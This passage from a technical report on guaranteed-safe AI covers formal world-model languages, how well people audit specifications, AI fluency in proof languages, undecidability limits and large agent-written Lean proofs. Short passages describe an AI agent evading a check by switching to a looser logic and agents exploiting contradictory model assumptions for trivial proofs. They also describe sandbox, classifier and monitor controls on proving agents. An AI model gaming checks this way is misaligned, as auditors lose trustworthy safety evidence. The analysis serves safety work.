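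The statement can still be wrong, and only the user knows what they intended. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that users must check the statement themselves, so it should read as much like ordinary language as possible. Lahiri thinks software can do part of the checking by testing the statement on correct pairs of inputs and outputs. A good statement should accept each pair and reject it if the output is changed.

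This method caught a mistake that expert reviewers had missed. A language model had written a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that occur in both lists, with no repeats. The reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The correct version also requires the result to contain every common element.

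### Choosing a small logic in CatColab

CatColab is a modelling tool from the Topos Institute, a research organisation for applied category theory. The user first chooses a small logic, which determines what kinds of things a model can contain and how they can connect. The user then builds the model as a diagram or table, and a type checker rejects anything that breaks the logic's rules.

Patterson (2026), in *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, proposes several such logics, using double categories like those behind the theory of wirings. One is for stock-and-flow diagrams, in which every flow has a rate v, a stock it leaves and a stock it enters. The flow subtracts v from the first stock's rate of change and adds v to the second's.

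For the tank, the stocks could be the mains, the tank and the drain. One flow runs from the mains to the tank at 4 litres a minute while the pump is on, and another runs from the tank to the drain at d litres a minute. If an AI system writes a model that adds water to the tank without taking it from anywhere, the model fails the check. But a model in which the pump runs backwards, from the tank to the mains, passes, so a person has to notice that the arrow points the wrong way.

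Another of Patterson's logics covers differential equations in general. Its basic element is a contribution to one variable's rate of change, so it can describe more systems, but it would also allow a model in which water comes from nowhere.

These logics were a design proposal in February 2026, when CatColab supported only a simpler kind of stock-and-flow diagram. None of the document's example logics includes probabilities, so none can express the tank's specification.

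### The airline data

The CatColab team's essay, in the notebook hosted by Ink & Switch, shows how a person and a language model could build a model together. It uses a public sample of US flight itineraries, which the Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes every quarter in three tables named Ticket, Market and Coupon. Each row in Ticket is a whole itinerary, each row in Market is one direction of travel, and each row in Coupon is a single flight. Each coupon refers to a market and a ticket, and each market refers to a ticket.

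The team starts with a loose structure. The language model writes a schema, which describes the tables and their links, and treats all other data as plain text. It then imports the data. The type checker checks that every link leads to an existing row and reports any that don't.

The next step is to add constraints. A coupon's ticket should be the same as the ticket of the coupon's market:

coupon → market → ticket = coupon → ticket

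If the type checker confirms this for every row, the direct link from coupon to ticket is redundant. The team can replace that column with a formula, so that the two routes always lead to the same ticket. Language models are good at suggesting further constraints, such as that every ticket has at least one market. Many of their suggestions pass the check, but some fail. The team also replaces plain text with stricter types, which takes some common sense, because a column of zeros and ones may mean "no" and "yes".

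Finally, the team asks the language model to change the schema's structure by creating a separate Airport table and linking the other tables to it. The original tables repeat each airport's state and country wherever the airport occurs. In CatColab, a formal mapping between the old and new schemas also determines how to move the data. With an ordinary database, programmers usually write special code for this.

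The type checker can establish only that a constraint holds in the data it has. If the tank's record contains no pump failures, the checker will accept the false constraint that the level never rises after an "off" command. A program fitted to the same record could also leave out pump failures. In CatColab, the false constraint would at least be a separate line in the schema, where an engineer who knows that pumps fail could reject it.

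### Programs as diagrams in alifib

In the language alifib, a diagram is the program, the stored data and the object that the proof assistant checks. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who leads its development, explains it in another post in the notebook hosted by Ink & Switch. His first example has one point, two arrows and one rule:

```
pt,
a: pt -> pt,
b: pt -> pt,
swap: a b -> b a
```

A word such as `a b a b` is a row of arrows, so it is a one-dimensional diagram. The rule replaces `a b` with `b a` wherever it occurs. Three swaps turn the word into `b b a a`:

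a b a b → b a a b → b a b a → b b a a

alifib adds a two-dimensional piece for each swap instead of overwriting the word. The finished diagram has the first word along one edge, the last word along the opposite edge and the three swaps in between. This diagram is a complete record of the run, which alifib can store, replay or use as data for another computation. In general, a computation on n-dimensional data is a diagram with n + 1 dimensions. When alifib calculates 57 × (12 + 30), it returns a diagram of the whole calculation, with 2394 on its output edge.

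AI agents can use the same modelling tools as people. In alifib, a small kernel accepts or rejects each step, so an unreliable agent can waste time but can't add an invalid step. KeYmaera X uses a kernel in the same way, but alifib also lets users inspect what a program did in a particular run. An hour of the tank's operation might become a diagram with 60 commands, each connected to the reading and the rule that produced it.

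This wouldn't show whether the pump operated as commanded, and the kernel would accept badly chosen rules as well as good ones. Hadzihasanovic's examples come from arithmetic, rewriting and pure mathematics, and none involves random failures or flowing water. An auditor would also need help with long runs, because a diagram with millions of pieces is no easier to read than a log of the same length.

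### Narrow languages that people can change

The CatColab essay on Ink & Switch argues for languages that are narrow but easy to change. People usually prefer broad ones, such as spreadsheets and general programming languages, because they hate being unable to express what they want. But broad languages leave many assumptions unwritten. An experienced programmer may notice that a change conflicts with one, but a language model tends to make the change in the easiest way and continue. A narrow language turns some of these assumptions into rules that a machine enforces. When a rule blocks something useful, people should be able to revise the language without starting again.

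That flexibility is risky if an AI agent can also revise the rules. An agent whose model fails the stock-and-flow check could switch to the logic for differential equations, where the same mistake passes. So an auditor must review changes to the language at least as carefully as changes to the model.

The essay also describes the opposing view, that people never need to look inside a formal model. They would state what they want in English, an AI system would build the model, and they would judge it by whether it served its purpose. The essay argues in response that building models forces people to clarify their ideas, and that giving this up would weaken human capability.

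That is a good reason for people to keep building models, but it doesn't show that looking inside makes a system safer. A stronger reply for guaranteed-safe AI is that people can't judge the tank's model by results, because an overflow with a probability of 3.3 in 100,000 would almost never occur in a trial, so someone has to examine the model's assumptions. But the opposing view would gain support if people are bad at reading formal models.

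### How well people read specifications

Early evidence on whether people can check formal specifications was discouraging. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people, including 13 familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification of the blue team's movements in signal temporal logic, which combines operators such as "always" and "eventually" with time limits and numerical conditions. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no such plan existed.

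Participants in the test were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which are the ones an auditor most needs to catch. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the specification as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

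The aerospace engineers who corrected 13 mistranslated formulas within ten minutes did much better than the participants in Siu and colleagues' study. But the engineers only had to match each formula to one sentence. Siu and colleagues asked people to consider every plan that a specification allowed, and an auditor of a world model has to do both.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that found a similar bias in a simpler task. In it, 86 Python programmers judged whether assertions written by language models correctly described short functions. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better. For one function, 92% accepted the correct assertion and only 10% spotted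 the error in the incorrect one.

Explanations in English didn't improve accuracy overall. Accuracy was 63% without an explanation and 54% when the explanation left out part of what the assertion required. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete explanations than with exact ones. Incomplete explanations also made people more confident. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

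This confidence is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether a specification is clear. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions, but nobody tested whether the students had understood them.

Asking people about concrete cases works better. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. The user might then have to say whether the common elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

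The same method would catch the reversed if-then in the requirement for the tank's controller. The correct formula forbids the command "on" at 95 litres, and the reversed one allows it. Anyone can answer "May the pump run at 95 litres?" without reading either formula. The method doesn't work for a limit on probability, because no single run can violate one, so an auditor still has to read the number and check that it applies to every pattern of demand.

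### How well AI systems write formal languages

Researchers have mostly measured AI fluency on software. In vericoding, an AI system receives a formal specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that finds many proof steps automatically. Verus does the same for Rust programs, but also has to deal with details such as the largest number a variable can hold. In Lean, the model usually has to supply more of the proof itself.

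The tasks were not the same in each language, so the differences might have come from the tasks. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, removed this problem by writing equivalent specifications for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Dafny again came first:

| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
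| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

The mistakes also differed by language. In Dafny, the models could usually work mainly on the logic. In Verus they often had trouble with syntax, and in Lean they struggled to find proof steps and sometimes used lemmas that didn't exist.

AI systems have improved quickly since then. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports verifying 92.7% of the 782 programs in an older Dafny benchmark. Lean has largely caught up on small programs. In 2025, the best systems completed only one of the 161 problems in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark covering every step from an English description to a verified program. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), newer AI agents with access to Lean's tools solved up to 96.2% of the problems whose reference materials were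 sound.

Larger projects are harder for AI agents. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) includes 43 Lean projects, each with several connected modules. The best agent fully solved 27 of them. Agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of building reusable lemmas. A shared world model would need such lemmas because its parts also depend on one another.

### Fluent but unfaithful specifications

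Vericoding assumes that the specification is right. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write specifications that match an English requirement. Each model was given the requirement and a C program that might be wrong, and was asked for a formal specification of what the program should do. For 903 incorrect programs, each of three models wrote a faithful specification only about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 produced valid syntax far more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (81% against 54%) but wrote faithful specifications only slightly more often (26% against 25%).

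Some specifications described the faulty program's behaviour, so the verifier approved the fault. The true figures may be higher, because the models had their reasoning mode switched off and the researchers couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications. An auditor could reduce the risk by having one AI system write the specification before another writes the controller, so that the first system can't copy the second's mistakes.

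People also write faulty specifications. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. AI agents had discovered the faults while trying to complete the tasks. Ye and colleagues use this ability by letting agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy. Ordinary tests can also expose weak specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), weak specifications consistently made tests fail, even when the program passed verification.

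These results suggest that dividing the work would be better than asking people to read everything. AI agents can search for counterexamples, a checker can confirm them, and people can decide whether each one matters. People would still need to look inside the model, but they would have specific questions to answer.

### Whether a new language can compete with Lean

AI systems will probably be less fluent in a new language at first. Bursuc and colleagues tested models on Lean tasks, some of which used a recent addition to the language. At least one model solved only 7.6% of those, compared with 27% across all the Lean tasks. They attribute this mainly to the feature being new and expect rapid improvement.

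This disadvantage may not last, since GPT-5 could already write difficult proofs for KeYmaera X, which has far fewer users than Lean. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a model that learned from a verifier's feedback and also improved in a proof language it was not trained on. If models can learn how to work with verifiers in general, clear error messages may matter more for CatColab and alifib than a large library of examples. Dafny's lead over Lean also suggests that a language's design affects how easily AI systems can use it.

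Readability is a better reason to build a new language, but there appears to be no published test of whether people find more mistakes in a CatColab or alifib diagram than in the same model written in Lean. The results for decision trees and English translations give little reason to assume they would.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a plan for a suitable experiment on another formal language, computational type theory. Software engineers who know neither this language nor Lean will answer questions about specifications written in each. Some questions will have no answer in the specification, and one specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory.

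CatColab's team could run a similar test with the tank. They could reverse the pump in one version and limit demand to between 1 and 3 litres in another, then count how many auditors notice each error. A diagram would probably help auditors notice the reversed pump, but it might not help them notice the wrong demand range, because they have to know that on some nights nobody uses any water.

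## How expressiveness trades against tractable proof

A language that can describe more systems can also describe ones that are harder to prove safe. The two tables below compare the main languages, first on what a modeller can express and then on what a verifier can prove.

| Language | State | Time | Chance | Knightian uncertainty | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Finitely many states | Steps, or continuous time for some models | Known probabilities | Open choices | Modules that share actions |
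| KeYmaera X (basic logic) | Real numbers | Continuous, with discrete switches | None | Open choices | Programs made of smaller programs |
| Church, Stan, Gen, Dice | From true-or-false values to whole functions, depending on the language | Program steps | Known probabilities | None | Functions |
| HeyVL (Caesar's language) | Numbers with no upper limit | Program steps | Known probabilities, discrete only | Open choices | Programs made of smaller programs |
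| IMP | Finitely many values | Program steps | Known probabilities | Named unknown choices | Programs that keep their names separate |
| SDCPNs | Tokens that carry real numbers | Continuous, with jumps | Random delays and noise | None | Local nets joined by arcs |
| Double operadic theory | Depends on the kind of model | Steps or continuous | Random runs | Open choices, but not yet together with chance | Wirings |

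| Language | Specification | Form of certificate | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Limits on the probability of events over time | One number per state | One pass through the model |
| KeYmaera X (basic logic) | A condition that is true after every run | Invariants and proof steps | Low, except for real arithmetic, which can take doubly exponential time |
| Church, Stan, Gen, Dice | The probability of an event | None | The auditor has to repeat the calculation |
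| HeyVL (Caesar's language) | A limit on a probability or an average | An invariant for each loop | Seconds for short programs |
| IMP | Upper and lower probabilities | None | Repeating the calculation takes exponential time for exact ranges, or one pass for looser ones |
| SDCPNs | The probability of an event | None in general | Simulation gives only estimates |
| Double operadic theory | Safety or stability | An invariant or Lyapunov function for each part | One check for each part and one for the wiring |

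When a language model writes a world model as a program, the world model has the strengths and weaknesses of the programming language. The tables leave out CatColab and alifib because their published examples contain no probabilities.

No row offers everything needed to model the tank: a continuous level, a known failure rate, an unknown demand and a checkable limit on the probability of overflow. HeyVL comes closest if the modeller treats each minute as one step, but the modeller then needs a separate argument to cover the time between readings.

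### What the certificates share

The certificates all replace a claim about every possible run with a claim about a single step. In PRISM, recomputing the numbers from one step to the next must not raise any of them. A KeYmaera X invariant must still hold after one pass through the loop, and a Caesar invariant must not rise on average over one pass. A Lyapunov function must fall at every moment. Supermartingale certificates follow the same pattern.

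The languages differ in how they represent the function that has to pass this test. A table needs one entry per state, and checking an entry takes only arithmetic with fractions. A formula such as x < 92 + 4n covers infinitely many states in one line, but a solver has to show that the step condition holds for all of them. A neural network can represent functions for which nobody knows a formula, but checking it requires dividing the state space into a fine grid. So a more compact certificate often takes more computation to check.

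### Which features make proof hard

A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every input in finite time. Some verification problems are decidable and fast to solve, others are decidable but slow to solve, and others are undecidable. Usually an identifiable feature of the language is responsible.

Finite Markov decision processes are the easy case. Let V(s) be a number for each state s, equal to 1 in unsafe states and at least 0 elsewhere. For every other state and every choice a, require

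V(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The smallest numbers that satisfy these conditions are the worst-case probabilities of ever reaching an unsafe state. Finding them is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in time polynomial in the number of states and choices. However, the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the model, which is the state explosion that limits PRISM.

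Real-valued variables can make reachability undecidable. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, which have finitely many modes and some clocks that all run at the same speed and that the system can reset. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the system can also pause, makes reachability undecidable.

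Mitra's *Reachability analysis* presents a proof, by reduction from two-counter machines, that reachability is undecidable for a closely related class of hybrid automata. A two-counter machine can add 1 to either counter, subtract 1, and test for zero, which is enough to run any computer program. Roughly, a real variable can store a counter with value n as 1/2ⁿ, so that halving the variable adds 1 to the counter and doubling it subtracts 1. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. KeYmaera X's logic can also describe such systems, which is one reason its completeness is only relative.

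The encoding needs a precision that no physical system has. If the variable were a volume of water in litres, a counter value of 85 would correspond to less than one molecule.

Partial observation can make planning undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold when the planner has no fixed time limit and only probabilistic information about the state. With a fixed time limit and finitely many actions and observations, the problem is decidable because an algorithm could try every plan, though there may be a huge number of them.

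This matters for verification because an adversary is a kind of planner. Suppose people must choose their demand in advance, without seeing which pump commands fail. No algorithm can decide, for every finite model with no time limit, whether some such demand pushes the risk above a given threshold. If the demand may react to every fault, the problem becomes the linear program above. Giving the adversary more information makes the proof easier, but the resulting bound may be too high.

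Conditioning on the exact value of a continuous quantity can also be uncomputable. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs two random quantities between 0 and 1 that a computer can sample to any accuracy, but the distribution of one given the exact value of the other encodes which programs halt. No inference algorithm can therefore work for every probabilistic program, even with unlimited time.

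Ackerman and colleagues also showed that conditioning is computable for discrete quantities, for quantities with a computable conditional density, and for measurements with independent, sufficiently smooth noise. Conditioning on a water gauge reading with ordinary measurement error is therefore computable. Computable inference can still be slow. For example, if a program draws a random password and conditions on the scrambled form that websites store, inferring the password requires cracking it.

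### Why termination is harder than halting

A probabilistic program terminates almost surely if it stops with probability 1. A program that tosses a coin until it lands tails terminates almost surely because, although it could in theory toss heads forever, the probability of that is zero. Kaminski and Katoen (2015) proved in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* that deciding almost-sure termination is harder than the halting problem.

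Their proof starts with an ordinary program Q that makes no random choices. One numbers Q's possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and writes this probabilistic program:

```
i := 0
while a fair coin lands heads: i := i + 1
run Q on input number i
```

The program picks each input i = 0, 1, 2, … with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ and runs Q on it, so every input has some chance of being picked. If Q halts on every input, the whole program halts with probability 1. If Q runs forever on even one input i, the whole program runs forever with probability at least 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. An algorithm that decided almost-sure termination would therefore decide whether Q halts on every input.

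Deciding whether Q halts on every input is harder than deciding whether it halts on one given input. Suppose a device could tell whether any given program halts on any given input. Using it to test Q on each input in turn would eventually find an input on which Q runs forever, if one existed, but the testing would never end if none did. A full proof shows that no other procedure using the device can always decide the question either.

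Deciding whether an ordinary program halts on all inputs is harder than deciding whether it halts on one given input. Kaminski and Katoen found that almost-sure termination is equally hard to decide in both cases, because a probabilistic program can pick any input at random in a single run.

Their results on averages bear more directly on safety. A computer can approximate a program's expected outcome from below as closely as one likes, but in general not from above. Running a program for a limited time, such as by cutting a loop off after ten passes in Caesar, gives only a lower bound, because harm may still come later. A safety specification needs an upper bound, which is harder to compute. The tank example avoids this difficulty because its specification covers only 60 readings.

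### Five ways round the limits

The most common remedy is to restrict the language. PRISM allows only finitely many states, and Dice excludes recursion. For hybrid systems, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues gave an algorithm for initialized rectangular automata in the 1998 journal version of *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*. In these automata, each variable changes at a rate within fixed limits, independently of the others, and resets whenever those limits change. Many ordinary systems don't qualify. The tank's level rises by 1 to 4 litres a minute with the pump on and falls by 0 to 3 with it off, so the tank would qualify only if the water reset to a fixed level each time the pump switched, which it doesn't.

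Another remedy is to nest a restricted language in a rich one, and use each for the part of the proof that suits it. KeYmaera X can prove that the tank's level stays below 92 + 4n litres after n pump failures. The remaining problem is to count failures, which takes a model with only 244 states: four cases for the number of failures (0, 1, 2, or at least 3) times 61 for the number of readings left. PRISM can solve this model immediately, but someone has to prove that it counts failures correctly and that its answer applies to the hybrid program. This is easy for the tank, but for a neural controller and a power grid, the proof that connects the two languages might take most of the effort.

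Over-approximation means proving the claim about a sound abstraction instead of the detailed model. This can cause false alarms, which can depend on arbitrary details of the abstraction. If the modeller groups the tank's levels into bands two litres wide, with edges at even numbers, an overflow still takes three pump failures and the bound stays at 3.3 in 100,000. With bands three litres wide and edges at 87, 90, 93 and so on, the starting band extends almost to 93 litres. One failure can then lead to the band from 96 to 99, and another to an overflow. The bound rises to 1.7 in 1,000, so the same tank now fails its specification.

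One can also accept a small numerical tolerance. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) studied formulas about real numbers that may contain functions such as sines and exponentials, for which exact truth is undecidable in general. Their procedures determine either that a formula has no solution or that it has one after every condition is relaxed by a small amount δ. With bounded variables, this problem is decidable for any positive δ. If the formula describes a violation of the specification, "no solution" proves safety. The other answer may mean that the system violates the specification or only that it comes close to doing so.

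This method requires some slack in the specification. Without pump failures, the tank's level never reaches 92 litres, but it can come arbitrarily close, because the pump may start at just under 88. A solver with a tolerance of 0.01 can prove that the level never reaches 92.5, but not that it never reaches 92. Engineers can usually accept this, since a tank that is safe only if every measurement is exact isn't safe in practice. To apply the method to hybrid systems, they also have to limit the time and the number of switches, or supply an invariant.

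The remaining option is to search freely, with an untrusted AI system if necessary, and check only the certificate. But a failed search proves nothing, and some safe systems have no certificate at all. For example, a tank might flood if and only if some program Q halts. If every safe tank of this kind had a certificate, one could decide whether any Q halts by running it while checking every possible certificate in turn, since eventually either Q would halt or a valid certificate would turn up. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so for any sound proof system with a checker that always finishes, some of these tanks are safe but have no certificate.

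### Three large proofs by AI agents

This option has become much more attractive because AI agents now find very long proofs. Ammann writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and that AI tools stand to change this. As evidence that verified software is worth having, she cites a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The best evidence that proof effort can be reduced comes from mathematics.

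| Theorem | Agents | Time | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, November 2026 | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million |

All three proofs are in Lean. For comparison, Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that 15 people needed six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, one step in the classification of finite simple groups.

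Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how agents based on its Claude models turned a simplified version of this proof into 29,500 intermediate theorems that Lean could check. A researcher gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to do next. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which.

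In the November experiment, the agents had only general tools and a shared database. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that they used a third as many output tokens as the September team. However, they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the September proof, so the experiment shows how quickly a large team can rebuild a known proof. The nine-fold gain in speed also came from using many more agents. Even 99 agents working without a break for 11 days would have used fewer agent-hours than 1,000 agents did in 28.7 hours.

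The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, and that the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems and many small errors in the published arguments. The most serious problem was in the argument for one of the main intermediate results, which the formal proof reaches by a different route. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 715 papers and books among the project's sources.

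### What cheaper search changes

These results weaken the main reason for restricting a language. Designers left out real numbers, recursion or unbounded loops so that a fixed algorithm could find every proof. If agents can find most of the proofs that matter in a rich language, a modeller loses less by using one. KeYmaera X and Lean benefit most, because their checkers were already good and the difficulty was the human effort that proofs required.

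Faster proof search also helps when a change to the model, such as a new pump, invalidates a certificate. If finding a new proof takes a day instead of a year, the team can search for one after every change. The agents can look for counterexamples at the same time, in case the claim is now false.

The agents in Anthropic's Fermat project mostly translated proofs that people had already written, which limits the project as evidence about safety proofs, because nobody has written a comparable body of proofs for the safety of a particular power grid. AI systems can also find new arguments. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics, and GPT-5 found its own argument for the predator and prey problem in KeYmaera X. A bigger difference is that safety proofs often involve sprawling systems with few regularities, and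 no project of this size has yet tested agents on such a system.

Letting agents search freely also carries a risk, because the proof checker rejects false proofs but doesn't control what a thousand agents do while they search. In the November experiment, each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Guaranteed-safe AI would need similar, unproven precautions for its own provers.

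### What cheaper search can't change

An AI prover is still an algorithm, so the undecidability results apply to it. A developer may still get the proof they need, because they need one only for the system about to be released, not a method that works for every system. If the prover can't find one, the developer can simplify the controller, add a monitor or loosen the specification. The drawback is that some safe and useful systems will never qualify for release. This drawback could be serious for the most capable AI systems, whose designs developers choose for performance rather than ease of proof.

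Certificate size is a more practical limit. Better search can shorten certificates, and the second Fermat proof was a seventh as long as the first. For the tank, a short formula replaces a table with thousands of entries. But not every true claim has a short proof. For the initialized rectangular automata that Henzinger and colleagues studied, deciding reachability is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If every safe automaton of this kind had a polynomial-length certificate that could be checked in polynomial time, PSPACE would equal NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists doubt that. If they are right, some of these automata are safe but have only very long certificates.

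Long certificates are tolerable if machines can check them in parallel. Ammann expects proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far, and wants a checker that can process many steps at once. Such a checker would help with a proof of 43 million lines, but not with a table that needs an entry for each of the 10¹³ states of ten different tanks that feed one another.

Easier proof search also doesn't help people check that they have proved the right thing. This check was easy in the Fermat project, because the theorem fits on one line, a program confirmed that the formal statement matched the one in Lean's main library, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to read, because its statement depends on the definitions of eighteen infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A world model is harder still, because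 no library contains an agreed statement of how a household uses water, and people often miss errors in much shorter formal statements.

A powerful prover can make a bad model more dangerous. Suppose one engineer adds the assumption that people always draw at least 1 litre a minute, and another adds that an empty house draws nothing. If the model also assumes that the house is empty on some nights, it contradicts itself, and a proof that the tank never overflows becomes trivial, as it did with the impossible demand in KeYmaera X. A person writing the proof by hand might never combine the two assumptions. Agents that look for the shortest proof probably would, and the checker would accept the result. The developer should therefore first have the agents try to derive a contradiction from the model alone. Finding one would show that the model is wrong, though the agents may miss a contradiction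 that is there.
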